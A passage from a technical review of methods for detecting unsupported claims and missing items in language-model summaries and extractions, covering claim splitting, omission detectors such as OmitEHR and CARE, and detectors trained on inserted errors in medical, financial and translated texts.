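A checker that reads a long output as a whole can miss an error among the correct parts. Oukelmoun and colleagues applied DeBERTa to whole news summaries and caught 52% of the faulty ones, with a precision of 83%. When they split the summaries into claims, they caught 96–100%, but precision fell to 58–64%. In the second test they also divided the source into passages, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from splitting the summaries.

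Precision can fall because false alarms accumulate. In this system, a single claim with a score of zero or below flags the whole summary. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, independently of each other, it will flag 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of entirely correct outputs that contain ten claims. The problem is much smaller in extraction if the corrector acts on single items, because a false alarm on one item then doesn't affect the other nine.

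Tang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from splitting claims into separate facts. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck's by 1.4, while multiplying the cost by two to four. The claims they tested were mostly single sentences containing two to four facts, and they had trained MiniCheck to check every fact in a sentence. Splitting probably helps more when the output is longer or the checker hasn't been trained this way.

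GauntletScore's results fit this explanation. The system, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, splits claims into parts and has several models check the parts. On multi-sentence summaries of news articles, it caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models, reading each summary whole, caught 21. On WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, it accepted 71% of the supported claims, while the same component model accepted 88%. Many of its errors there came from rejecting fair paraphrases or claims with a trivial unsupported detail. On RAGTruth, its balanced accuracy was two points higher than the component model's, but its precision was 34%, compared with 48%. Some of these differences come from combining several models, so they don't isolate the effect of splitting either.

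Splitting a sentence into parts can also prevent false alarms when its evidence is scattered. *WebCiteS* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined summaries of Chinese web pages in which one sentence often draws on several pages. In those cases no single page entails the whole sentence, so an NLI model may find no support for it. Checking the parts separately let the system find 82.3% of the citations that human annotators had chosen, up from 74.5%, with no loss of citation precision.

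The splitter makes mistakes of its own:

- **Lost content.** Deng and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to split sentences, and its claims preserved the full content of 92% of them. If the splitter drops a wrong detail, the detector never sees it.
- **Altered content.** About 1% of the model's claims didn't follow from the original sentence. An altered claim can cause a false alarm or hide an error by correcting it, so Oukelmoun and colleagues instruct their splitter to copy the original wording.
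- **Lost context.** A pronoun may no longer have anything to refer to. "She succeeds Peter Lind" is hard to check without knowing who "she" is. Oukelmoun and colleagues call this the main bottleneck of their system, because such claims can appear to contradict the source.

Deng and colleagues calculated the first two figures with an NLI model, so the figures include that model's errors.

### Finding duplicates

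Two items are duplicates if each entails the other, as with "Marlow makes pressure sensors" and "Marlow is a manufacturer of pressure sensors". One-way entailment needs a separate rule, such as keeping the more specific item. For example, "Marlow will open a plant in Gdańsk next spring" entails "Marlow will open a plant in Gdańsk", but the second doesn't entail the first, and deleting the first would lose the date.

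When several claims in a splitter's output entail each other, Deng and colleagues treat them as duplicates and keep only the first. About 2% of the claims from their splitters were duplicates.

This approach can reuse the NLI model that checks items against the source, but it requires a comparison for each ordered pair of items. A list of n items has n(n − 1) such pairs, or 2,450 for 50 items. A schema can reduce this number because the system then needs to compare only values of the same field.

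### When a ready-made checker fits poorly

A checker that scores well on a general benchmark may still fail on a particular extraction task. In *Kastor*, Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model to extract names, aliases and dates of birth and death from Wikipedia abstracts about people. An annotator reviewed the items that differed from the answer key. The researchers also scored these items with two public models, a general NLI model and Triplet Critic, which judges whether a text supports a triple (a subject, a property and a value). Neither model performed well. The paper plots the NLI scores but doesn't report precision or recall, so it is hard to tell how poorly they performed.

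The same models' average scores seemed to reflect the quality of a whole dataset, even when the models could not tell which difficult items were correct. After the annotator corrected one dataset, its average Triplet Critic score rose from 0.55 to 0.75 and its average NLI score rose from 0.42 to 0.60.

Ringwald and colleagues attribute the failure to the particular properties they extracted. Their examples suggest several ways in which a general checker could go wrong:

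| Text | Extracted value | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Larroux, "better known as Laylow" | Alias: Jeremy Larroux | real name in the wrong field |
| Peter Woon died in May 2014 | Date of death: 2014-05-14 | invented day |
| Mariano Garchitorena y Chereau | Name: Mariano Garchitorena | incomplete name |

All three values overlap heavily with the text. Rao and colleagues found that their checker sometimes accepted claims merely because they shared words with the document, and a checker with the same tendency would miss these errors. The shortened name is a different problem because the text arguably supports it. It is wrong only because the task requires the full name, a rule that general entailment training doesn't teach and the template sentence may not express.

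A simple rule could check whether the full date appears in the text, but such rules can also make mistakes. Hobbs and Hinson added a rule that compared the numbers in a claim with those in its source. It caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones.

A strong checker can also fail when the subject changes. MiniCheck-7B scored 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact, but Rao and colleagues measured only 50.0% on scientific claims and 51.3% on claims that require arithmetic, both close to chance. ThinknCheck scored 52.2% on the arithmetic claims, and adding about 1,000 scientific and arithmetic examples to its training data raised this to 61.0%. Domain fit therefore depends on the subject, the kind of reasoning and the task's rules for an acceptable value. A test on labelled errors from a given schema can show whether a checker suits that schema, which a benchmark average can't.

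## Detecting missing items

A detector cannot find a missing item by checking only what the output contains. Every line of the Marlow list could match the source even though the list omits the Gdańsk plant. The detector has to go through the source and judge, for each fact, whether the task requires it (importance) and whether the output already contains it, perhaps in different words (coverage). A detector that judges importance poorly will flag trivia, and one that judges coverage poorly will flag facts that the output already states.

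A fixed schema mostly determines in advance which items are important. If the Marlow schema has a field for planned sites and the generator leaves it blank, the detector only has to decide whether the notice gives a value. With a summary, or a list of relations with no fixed length, the detector must also judge which items are important enough to include. Most research on omissions concerns this harder case, and much of the recent work uses medical summaries, with sentences from the patient's record as the items.

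### Why absence is hard to detect

Language models can have trouble finding missing items even when they don't have to judge which items are important. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asking which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes. A short program that compares the two versions line by line would get every answer right. The best of the 14 models, all from early 2025 or before, had an average F1 of 71%.

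The same models were much better at finding added lines than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems, three models found them with an F1 of about 99%. Those three scored between 30% and 74% on deleted lines. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since a line from Harry Potter stands out in a poem.

Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deleted lines because of the attention mechanism, which weighs the tokens in the input against each other, and a deleted line leaves no token to attend to. To test this, they put a "missing line" marker at each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average F1 rose from 67% to 83%, and GPT-4.1-mini's rose from 36% to 52%. The markers also revealed the number and position of the gaps, so the improvement doesn't prove that attention is the cause. Models have improved a great deal since, so these scores are a poor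 guide to how current ones perform. The result is still a reason to have a generator print its empty fields instead of omitting them, because a printed blank marks the gap in much the same way.

Scores also tended to fall when fewer lines were missing. A detector paired with a good generator faces exactly that situation.

### How much the instructions matter

A detector may miss omissions because nobody told it to look for them. Park, Deng and colleagues showed this in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of step-by-step explanations for moral judgements about pictures. They made flawed versions of sound explanations by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail, then asked a large model to find the errors, using three different prompts. The last column below applies the earlier precision formula to a hypothetical set in which 10% of explanations lack a step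 and the rest are sound.

| Prompt | Omissions caught | False-alarm rate | Precision at a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether there is a factual or logical error | 31% | 20% | 15% |
| Defines omission, contradiction and hallucination | 79% | 20% | 31% |
| Also asks for a check for missing premises | 90% | 50% | 17% |

Defining the error types more than doubled recall without increasing false alarms. Pressing the model to look for missing premises raised recall by another 11 points, but the model then flagged half of the sound explanations. If 10% of explanations contained errors, its flags would be barely more reliable than with the vague prompt. The most aggressive prompt also lowered detection of contradictions from 98% to 82%.

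Wording had less effect on the other error types. Even the vague prompt caught 75% of contradictions and 82% of invented details. People answering the same vague question showed a similar pattern, reporting an error in 39% of the explanations with a missing step and 69% of those with a contradiction. Some of the removed steps may have seemed too obvious to state, in which case a reader who accepted the explanation wasn't clearly wrong.

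Repeating the question doesn't solve the problem. In a separate test, Park and colleagues asked about each explanation five times. A single call caught 28% of omissions on average, so five independent calls would together have caught about 81%. The five calls actually caught 42%, so they mostly missed the same omissions.

These were large prompted models. A fine-tuned detector learns what counts as an omission from its training examples, so the quality of those examples matters as much as prompt wording does for a prompted model.

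### The first trained omission detectors

In *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization* (2022), Zou, Song and colleagues trained two small encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, to read a conversation and its summary and mark each utterance whose content the summary should have included but didn't. They derived the training labels by comparing each summary with a human-written one. The best F1 was around 50% on most of the five datasets and 41% on long meeting transcripts. On everyday chats, RoBERTa's precision and recall were both just under 48%.

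RoBERTa's F1 on the chats rose from 43% when it processed one utterance at a time with the summary to 47% when it processed the whole conversation at once. An utterance's importance often depends on what the other speakers said.

Omissions were harder to detect in summaries from better summarisers. The detector's F1 was 56% on summaries from the weakest summariser and 38% on those from BART-large, one of the strongest. The share of omitted words it recovered fell much less, from 67% to 61%, so much of the drop in F1 probably comes from the base-rate effect described earlier, since better summarisers omit less.

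Zou and colleagues also tested how much correct flags would improve the summaries. When a second model rewrote each summary with the true list of omitted utterances, the summaries improved considerably. Adding wrong utterances to the list hurt the summaries more than removing right ones, so the researchers recommended that later work focus on precision.

### Hints about missing relations

In 2024, Ding and colleagues applied a similar idea to extraction with the system of hints mentioned earlier. Asking the large models for "as many as possible" hadn't fixed their low recall, and forcing them to keep writing only produced repeats. The system works in four steps:

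1. The large model extracts triples from the sentence.
2. A separate model finds the entities in the sentence, which are then paired up as candidates.
3. A small model scores each pair and discards the low-scoring ones.
4. The large model receives a second prompt containing its first answer, with the remaining pairs as hints.

The small model predicts only whether two entities are related. It does not receive the first extraction, so the large model has to identify which of the predicted relations are missing from its list.

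**Scoring.** The small model is a BERT-size encoder that turns each token of the sentence into a vector. Two further layers convert the vector for token i into two shorter vectors of 64 numbers, qᵢ and kᵢ. The score for a pair of tokens is

Aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · Rⱼ₋ᵢ kⱼ / √64

where R is a matrix that encodes the distance between the tokens. The score for two entities is the average of Aᵢⱼ over every token i in one and every token j in the other. If each word is one token, the score for "Marlow Instruments" and "Dana Okafor" is the average of four numbers. The system keeps a pair if its score is above zero, which for a single pair of tokens corresponds to a probability above one half.

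One pass through the encoder scores all the token pairs, so extra candidates add almost no computation. Working with tokens also makes the method less sensitive to errors in entity boundaries. The small model does not use relation types, partly because their labels are less reliable. In one training set, 20% of the triples were wrong, but only 6% of the entity pairs were.

**Labels.** Ordinary extraction datasets list the relations in each sentence, which provide the positive examples. For negative examples, Ding and colleagues use pairs of entities that both appear in labelled triples but never in the same one. They assume these pairs are unrelated, which is wrong only when an annotator recorded other relations for both entities but missed the one between them.

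In the Marlow notice, for example, an annotator might record that Okafor is Marlow's chief executive and that Okafor succeeded Lind, but not that Lind used to run Marlow. The small model would then learn to treat Marlow and Lind as unrelated. Ding and colleagues consider such cases rare, but when they occur, the detector learns to miss the same kind of item that the annotator missed.

Ding and colleagues fine-tuned the large models on about 800 sentences, then tested them with and without the hints. SKE21 is a Chinese dataset, and NYT10 comes from English news articles.

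| Large model and test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, SKE21 | 69.3% → 68.2% | 51.8% → 68.0% | 59.3% → 68.1% |
| Vicuna-13B, SKE21 sentences with at least five triples | 84.6% → 74.6% | 29.6% → 60.9% | 43.9% → 67.1% |
| Vicuna-13B, NYT10 | 71.0% → 61.0% | 62.9% → 65.9% | 66.7% → 63.3% |
| Qwen-7B, NYT10 | 66.3% → 65.5% | 56.3% → 75.4% | 60.9% → 70.1% |

On SKE21, the hints raised Vicuna's recall by 16 points and lowered its precision by only one. Recall doubled on the sentences with the most items. On NYT10, Vicuna gained three points of recall but lost ten of precision, so its F1 fell. This was the only fall in F1 among 15 combinations of fine-tuned model and dataset. The same method raised Qwen-7B's F1 on NYT10 by nine points, which suggests that the problem was how Vicuna used the hints.

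The filter mainly improves precision. When Ding and colleagues removed it and passed every pair of entities to Vicuna, precision fell from 59% to 32% and F1 from 58% to 41%, while recall barely changed. These results are for sentences with at least three triples in another news dataset. On crowded SKE21 sentences, removing the filter lowered F1 by less than three points.

The benefit of the hints is hard to judge because the study has no test in which the large model gets a second attempt without them. Some of the improvement may come from the extra attempt. Small models built for extraction also did well on their own. One of them, RERE, had an F1 of 82% on the longer SKE21 sentences, while the best large model with hints reached 68% on the whole dataset. The test sets differ, but a team with enough labels to train the pair scorer could perhaps have trained a small extractor instead.

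The second request roughly doubles the running time, and Ding and colleagues recommend a single pass for simple sentences.

Vicuna-13B is far weaker than current generators, and newer systems often look for missing relations without a trained detector. *SAFE* (2026) uses a "gleaning" prompt, in which a large model receives the text and the existing triples and is told to list any that are missing. This is simpler than training a pair scorer, and the model can check coverage directly because it sees the existing list. But the prompt implies that something is missing, and Park and colleagues' results suggest that such prompts can produce many false alarms.

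Another approach simplifies the text before extraction. *LLM-based Atomic Propositions help weak extractors* (2026) describes a model that rewrites complex sentences as short statements with one fact each. Small extractors did better with the original text plus these statements than with the text alone. A larger extractor, Qwen3-4B, performed better overall but used more compute. As the paper's title indicates, the method mainly helps weak extractors, so it may do little for a strong generator.

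### Learning importance from past summaries

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to find important facts missing from the brief hospital course, the section of a discharge summary that describes the patient's stay. The detector learns to judge importance from the facts clinicians chose to include in past summaries.

Lin and colleagues collected 5,000 hospital admissions, with 2.9 million sentences of notes. GPT-5-mini compared each sentence with the clinician's summary and gave it one of three labels. About 6% of the sentences stated something that was directly in the summary, 31% were indirectly related to it and 63% were unrelated. The researchers counted the direct and indirect sentences as important.

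They then fine-tuned BioClinRoBERTa, a medical encoder with a few hundred million parameters, to predict these labels from the notes alone. The model also receives inputs such as each sentence's position, the type of note and how often the sentence recurs. A small additional network compares the sentences from an admission with each other, and the model then estimates the probability that each sentence is important.

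When a language model writes a new summary, the system checks it as follows:

1. The encoder scores every sentence in the patient's notes.
2. The system removes exact repeats and keeps the 100 sentences with the highest scores.
3. A large model checks whether the new summary covers each of the 100.
4. The system presents the uncovered sentences as possible omissions, with the most important first.

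The small model therefore assesses importance, and a large model still checks coverage. The number of checks stays at 100 however long the notes are.

Lin and colleagues measured how well each model ranked sentences by importance using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen important sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one. Random guessing gives 0.5. On 750 new admissions, OmitEHR scored 0.828, a prompted GPT-5-mini 0.806, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies 0.767. Fine-tuning the encoder accounted for most of OmitEHR's advantage over a frozen version. Comparing sentences with each other added only 0.003, much less than Zou and colleagues gained from context, perhaps because details such as position and repetition already provide some of that context.

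OmitEHR's lead over GPT-5-mini is less certain than it looks, because GPT-5-mini also produced the labels that OmitEHR learned to predict. Those labels agreed only moderately with clinicians. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.45 and 0.41 between GPT-5-mini and each of two clinicians, and 0.65 between the clinicians themselves. On 300 sentences that the clinicians labelled, GPT-5-mini scored 0.857 and OmitEHR 0.820, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The small encoder therefore seems to rank sentences about as well as GPT-5-mini.

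Under a stricter definition of importance that counted only directly stated facts, a retrained version of the OmitEHR encoder scored an AUROC of 0.846 against the clinicians' labels, and the judge scored 0.691. The difference was again not statistically significant, but OmitEHR had a significant advantage on a related measure that puts more weight on precision. The clinicians disagreed mostly about whether a sentence was unrelated or indirectly related, which may explain why the stricter task separated the two models better.

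Two clinicians reviewed possible omissions from 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each summary, they saw the top ten candidates from OmitEHR and the top ten from a system in which GPT-5-mini judged importance. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked coverage in both systems.

| Clinicians' verdict | OmitEHR | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real omission, according to at least one | 141 of 250 (56%) | 83 of 250 (33%) |
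| Real omission, according to both | 71 of 250 (28%) | 17 of 250 (7%) |
| Not an omission, according to both | 109 of 250 (44%) | 167 of 250 (67%) |

OmitEHR did better by either standard, but its precision depends heavily on whose opinion counts. If these were items in a list scored by F1, the rule for additions would justify adding all of them at 56% precision, but at 28% it would do so only if the list's F1 were below 57%. OmitEHR's lead came from lower-ranked candidates. For the top candidate alone, at least one clinician confirmed 48% of OmitEHR's suggestions and 52% of the judge's.

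The gap is surprisingly large, since the two systems had ranked sentences almost equally well, each placing about 52% of the important sentences in its top 100. It may arise because GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge importance similarly. The summary would then already include most of what the judge rated highly, and the rest would be less important. A detector trained on clinicians' choices would be less likely to overlook the same things as the generator. Lin and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

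In practice, importance was harder to judge. Both clinicians rejected 109 of OmitEHR's candidates and gave the same reason for 68 of them. In 59 of those 68, the fact wasn't important enough, and in the other nine, the summary already covered it.

The clinicians who reviewed the candidates hadn't treated these patients, so each candidate came with a short explanation written by a language model, which may have influenced their judgments. The researchers also didn't mix in clearly covered or trivial sentences, so the review can't show how often the clinicians would have confirmed a false candidate.

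Lin and colleagues measured precision but not recall over all omissions. Measuring recall would have required clinicians to read about 580 sentences per admission or estimate the total from a sample. The limit of 100 sentences restricts recall. An average admission had about 220 sentences labelled important, and 48% of an admission's important sentences never reached the coverage check. Notes often repeat the same facts, so the share of facts lost at this stage is probably smaller. With the stricter definition, the retrained model placed 79% of the important sentences in its top 100.

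The training data also limit the encoder, which learns to treat an item as unimportant if clinicians at this hospital habitually leave it out of their summaries. All 5,000 admissions came from internal medicine at one hospital, so the model may have learned other local habits too.

**Cost.** Checking a summary took 18 to 20 seconds and cost $0.03 with GPT-5-mini as the coverage checker or $0.13 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly all of this was for the coverage checks, since scoring the sentences with the encoder cost about $0.002. Using the same large model to judge importance as well cost 5.6 to 6.7 times as much. Labelling the training data cost $678. The savings over using GPT-5-mini to judge importance would cover this after about 5,000 summaries, not counting the computing time for training.

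The method should also work for any task with a large archive of human work, such as company records that staff filled in by hand. Archived extractions have an advantage over archived summaries because a schema defines what staff were supposed to record.

### Other ways to test for omissions

OmitEHR takes its division into importance and coverage from an earlier system, *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026). CARE uses a language model, GPT-5-mini, to rate the importance and coverage of every source sentence five times, then averages the ratings. CARE flags a sentence if its importance is above one threshold and its lack of coverage is above another.

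CARE's main contribution is a way of choosing the two thresholds. The user sets a limit on the average share of omissions the system may miss, such as 15%. The system then tests pairs of thresholds on labelled documents, starting with those that flag the most sentences, and stops when it can no longer show with 95% confidence that the limit is met. It then picks the passing pair that flags the fewest sentences. The thresholds have to be set together. When Bedi and colleagues set the importance threshold correctly and then added a coverage threshold without testing the combination, the system missed 19% to 50% of omissions on average, depending on the dataset.

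With both thresholds set properly, CARE found 89% to 92% of the labelled omissions in five types of medical and scientific text. But reviewers would have to check the 26% of source sentences it flagged for chest X-ray reports and the 72% it flagged for biomedical articles. The biomedical figure is high partly because the labels counted 44% of the sentences in those articles as omissions. The published rates imply that a little over half of the flags on the biomedical articles were correct, compared with about a third on the X-ray reports, where omissions were rarer.

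When Bedi and colleagues kept GPT-5-mini's importance ratings but used a small DeBERTa entailment model to judge coverage, the share of sentences flagged rose from 29% to 57% in doctor–patient conversations and from 26% to 37% in X-ray reports. GPT-5 had produced the labels, which may have given GPT-5-mini an advantage. The result still suggests that judging coverage is harder to hand to a small model than judging importance, which is consistent with OmitEHR using its small model only to judge importance.

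In a trial with three clinicians and 75 reviews, clinicians working without CARE's flags caught 50% of the labelled omissions. The flags alone caught 57%, and the flags and the clinicians' own reading together caught 79%. Reviews took about 11 minutes with or without the flags. No clinician scored the corrected summaries, so the trial didn't establish that they were better.

Both systems ask a model directly whether the output contains a fact. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests for the fact indirectly, by changing it in the source, leaving the summary as it is, and measuring how much less likely the summary becomes. In the Marlow example, the system could check whether the summary mentions the planned plant by replacing "Gdańsk" with "Riga" in the notice. A summary that mentions Gdańsk should become much less likely, while the likelihood of one that omits the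 plant should hardly change.

The method averages the log-probability that a language model assigns to each token of the summary S, given the source X:

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) × Σ log p(sₜ | X, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

where T is the number of tokens in the summary and sₜ is token number t. The score is the drop from the original source to the altered one, ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′). A small drop suggests an omission. The language model doesn't need any fine-tuning, and it can be different from the generator, but the system needs access to its token probabilities.

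Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary contained a chosen fact and the other omitted it or made it vague. With up to three replacements for each fact, four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters had AUROCs between 0.764 and 0.825. A small entailment model that compared the fact with the summary had an AUROC of 0.640. Changing an unrelated fact had little effect, so the method responds to the chosen fact.

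COVERAGE-TRACE also responds to wording. If the summary copies a phrase from the source, replacing that phrase with a synonym can make the summary less likely even though the meaning hasn't changed. With a single replacement per fact, the AUROC was between 0.713 and 0.779, but it fell to between 0.591 and 0.624 after the researchers subtracted the effect of harmless rewording. This is a serious weakness for summaries, which often paraphrase. It may matter less in extraction, where many values are names, dates and numbers, and the method did best on quantities, with an AUROC of 0.888. The method also needs someone to supply the fact to test, so outside a fixed schema it would have to work alongside a model that judges which facts are important.

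## Training the detector

Training a detector usually takes six steps:

1. Run the generator on typical documents and keep its outputs.
2. Label the errors in those outputs, or create errors artificially.
3. Choose the unit that carries the label, such as a word, an item or a whole output.
4. Set the proportions of right and wrong examples.
5. Fine-tune a small model to predict the labels.
6. Calibrate its scores on outputs that contain errors at their natural rate.

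The second step is hard because natural errors can be very rare. In *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), two experts compared 1,161 human-written peer reviews with the papers under review and found only 20 unsupported claims. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) argues that even a well-defined system would have too few natural errors to use early in development. Many teams therefore create errors, but the detector may then learn to find only errors of that kind.

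### Sources of labelled errors

People can mark the errors in the generator's own outputs. This gives the detector examples of the kinds of error it needs to find, but annotators often disagree. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021), two annotators agreed 74% of the time on which parts of a summary were wrong. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) scored individual annotators against the majority of the others. The average F1 was 65% when measured by overlapping characters but 29% when the boundaries had to be identical. A detector as good as a typical annotator would therefore score poorly on an exact-match test.

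If staff have already filled in a database by hand, a program can compare the generator's output with it. This labels both redundant and missing items with little extra work, but gaps in the database and harmless differences in wording produce false labels. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) compared English manuals for farm machinery with their translations. Where the English contained an obligation such as "must", the translation lacked one in 40% of cases, but many of these differences were only stylistic, such as an imperative in place of "must be checked".

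**Inserted errors.** A rule can change a digit or a unit, and a language model can write subtler falsehoods. A program can create an omission by deleting a line from a correct list. However, a random deletion is as likely to remove an obvious fact as an obscure one, while a real generator probably omits obscure ones more often.

Inserting errors can also fail, because the model doesn't always produce the intended error. Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, asked GPT-4 to insert specific errors, and two doctors checked 198 of the resulting reports. The intended error was present in 95% of the reports meant to confuse left and right, but in only 63% of those meant to contain a wrong negation and 57% of those meant to misstate a change over time.

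Filtering out failed insertions can narrow the range of errors. Oksanen used a second model to reject doubtful insertions, then checked 30 of the rejected Finnish examples and found 26 valid. The filter was more likely to keep short changes in a single place, so errors that affect several parts of a sentence were probably too rare in the data.

A detector may also learn to recognise the style of the model that inserted the errors. Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Speech*, point out that in many datasets a machine wrote every false text and a person wrote every true one. A detector can then score well without checking any facts. Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025), in *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*, reduced this risk by having GPT-4o write both classes, rephrasing correct sentences for the true examples and adding wrong information for the false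 ones.

### Choosing the unit and the balance

The labelled unit should match what the corrector will act on. In extraction, this is usually a listed item or, for missing items, an empty field or a source sentence. Larger units make errors harder to find. In HalluPeer, the correlation between GPT-5.2's verdicts and the labels (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.56 for single sentences but 0.21 for whole reviews. Fine-tuning can remove this gap. A fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model reached about 0.7 on both.

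Ko and colleagues label sentences so that their verifier can check an answer while the generator is still writing it. Each training example is the beginning of an answer in which only the last sentence can be false. In use, however, any error the verifier misses stays in the text before the next sentence, and the training data has no examples with such earlier errors.

Developers usually include a far higher proportion of errors in the training data than the detector will encounter in use, because otherwise it may learn to flag almost nothing. Half of the reports in the radiology study contained errors, as did 52% of Oksanen's training examples.

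### Results on inserted errors

To train streaming verifiers, Ko and colleagues asked GPT-4o to turn correct sentences into plausible but false ones, then fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to tell the two apart. On two question-answering datasets, test accuracy was 86.8% and 81.7% for Mistral and 86.7% and 93.0% for Llama, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

These figures show that the models can recognise sentences that GPT-4o has falsified. Ko and colleagues didn't measure accuracy on errors that a generator made by itself, and they warn that some of their labels may be wrong. The verifiers also had no source document to check the answers against.

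The effect on real answers was mixed. When GPT-4o rewrote the sentences that the Mistral verifier flagged, a measure of factual correctness rose from 20.7 to 29.6 for Mistral 7B's answers but fell from 34.8 to 29.4 for GPT-4o's own. False alarms probably explain part of that fall, since rewriting only wrong sentences would be unlikely to lower the score so much.

In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) fine-tuned small models to find and correct errors in answers about company finances. Language models inserted six types of error into correct answers and tagged each one, for example by replacing "September 2018" with "August 2008". A program then discarded examples with broken tags or unintended changes. In a check of ten passages from each language model, three models had produced one unusable passage each, while Llama 4 Maverick had produced seven.

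The table gives F1 on test passages that Tan and colleagues made in the same way as the training data. In the last column, a flag counts as correct if the passage contains any error.

| Model | Training examples | Numbers | Dates | Contradictions | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) | 8,000 | 29% | 52% | 70% | 84% |
| Phi-4-mini | 36,000 | 51% | 66% | 84% | 88% |
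| Qwen3-4B | 36,000 | 48% | 59% | 83% | 90% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 36,000 | 86% | 93% | 94% | 98% |
| *o3, prompted* | none | 52% | 84% | 29% | 90% |

More data helped the smaller Phi model considerably, but it was still poor at identifying wrong numbers, which is a serious weakness for financial extraction. The scores in the last column make every model look better than it is, because 67.5% of the training examples contained errors, and at that rate, flagging every passage would give an F1 of 81%.

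Phi-4-mini's precision for any error was 88% and its recall was 89%. If the test set had the same mix as the training data, the false-alarm rate was about 26%. At an error rate of 10%, precision would then fall to about 27%. The same calculation gives about 76% for the larger Phi-4, so the two models differ much more in practical value than in F1, where the gap is nine points.

Tan and colleagues also trained models on FAVA, a set of about 35,000 passages with inserted errors in general knowledge. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024), which introduced FAVA, found that human reviewers rated FAVA's errors higher than those created with a single prompt. On FAVA, Phi-4 again outperformed o3, with an F1 of 92% against 90%. Phi-4-mini scored 89%.

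**Radiology.** Sun and colleagues built a dataset of 2,270 chest X-ray reports. GPT-4 wrote 828 correct reports and a faulty version of each, and it also inserted errors into copies of 307 real reports. RSNA's *Fine-tuned LLMs Boost Error Detection in Radiology Reports* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, quotes Sun on the advantages of synthetic reports, which include lower labelling costs and better protection of patients' privacy. F1 on the test set was as follows:

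| Model | Negation | Left/right | Change over time | Transcription | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 76.9% | 77.2% | 75.0% | 82.8% | 78.0% |
| BiomedBERT, fine-tuned | 70.8% | 84.5% | 42.6% | 64.9% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 74.1% | 80.6% | 64.6% | 53.7% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3-70B, not fine-tuned | 67.6% | 65.1% | 54.8% | 27.7% | 53.8% |

Fine-tuning raised Llama-3-70B's average score by 24 points. A fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, about a ninth of the size, achieved most of that benefit, averaging 74.9%. BiomedBERT, a small medical encoder, was best at detecting left/right errors but missed 70% of the errors about change over time. The test set had only about 30 errors of the latter type, so the scores for them are imprecise.

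Sun and colleagues then ran the fine-tuned Llama-3-70B and GPT-4 on 55,339 real reports. Both models flagged the same type of error in 606 reports, and two radiologists reviewed 200 of these. Both radiologists confirmed the error in 99 reports (49.5%), and at least one did in 163 (81.5%). Even though two models had to agree on each flag, both percentages are lower than the fine-tuned model's precision on the test set, which ranged from 83% to 91% depending on the error type. Nobody reviewed a sample of the unflagged reports, so recall on real errors is unknown.

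### Training a checker or a translator

A detector's training task can determine whether it reveals errors or hides them. Oksanen compared two ways of using EuroLLM-1.7B, a small multilingual model, to check translated manuals. The direct checker reads the English text and the translation and reports any differences. The back-translator turns the translation back into English so that an English speaker can compare it with the original, although in the tests a program made most of the comparisons.

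Oksanen trained the checker on about 17,000 examples, roughly half of them with inserted errors, and the back-translator on about 198,000 ordinary translation pairs. The tests covered 24 languages and 5,332 inserted errors. Detection rates before and after fine-tuning were:

| Inserted error | Direct checker | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 26% → 85% | 97% → 93% |
| Wrong unit | 15% → 62% | 100% → 88% |
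| Opposite word | 17% → 93% | 70% → 60% |
| Weakened obligation | 20% → 96% | 94% → 30% |
| Missing negation | 28% → 98% | 85% → 66% |
| Missing condition | 3% → 97% | scoring unreliable |

Fine-tuning improved the checker on every type of error, but it made back-translation worse at detecting errors, especially in obligations. In one example, the English text said that used oil "must be collected", and the altered Estonian translation said that it should be. The fine-tuned back-translator had learned what manuals normally say, so it wrote "must" again and hid the error. The checker had instead learned to report differences. Standard translation-quality scores rose at the same time, so they didn't reveal the problem.

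Extraction could have the same problem if a team trains a small model to repeat the extraction and then compares the two results. Both models might fill in the usual value for a field instead of the one in the source, and the comparison would then miss any error. Training the small model to check the generator's value against the source avoids this particular risk.

The checker often missed some kinds of errors that weren't in its training data. The training data contained numbers that had been doubled, halved or multiplied by 1.5, while the test data contained numbers that had a digit changed or were off by a factor of ten. Across three training runs, the checker caught 93–99% of changed digits and 86–95% of numbers that were ten times too large, but only 4–55% of those that were ten times too small. It never flagged the change from "Nm", a unit of torque, to "N".

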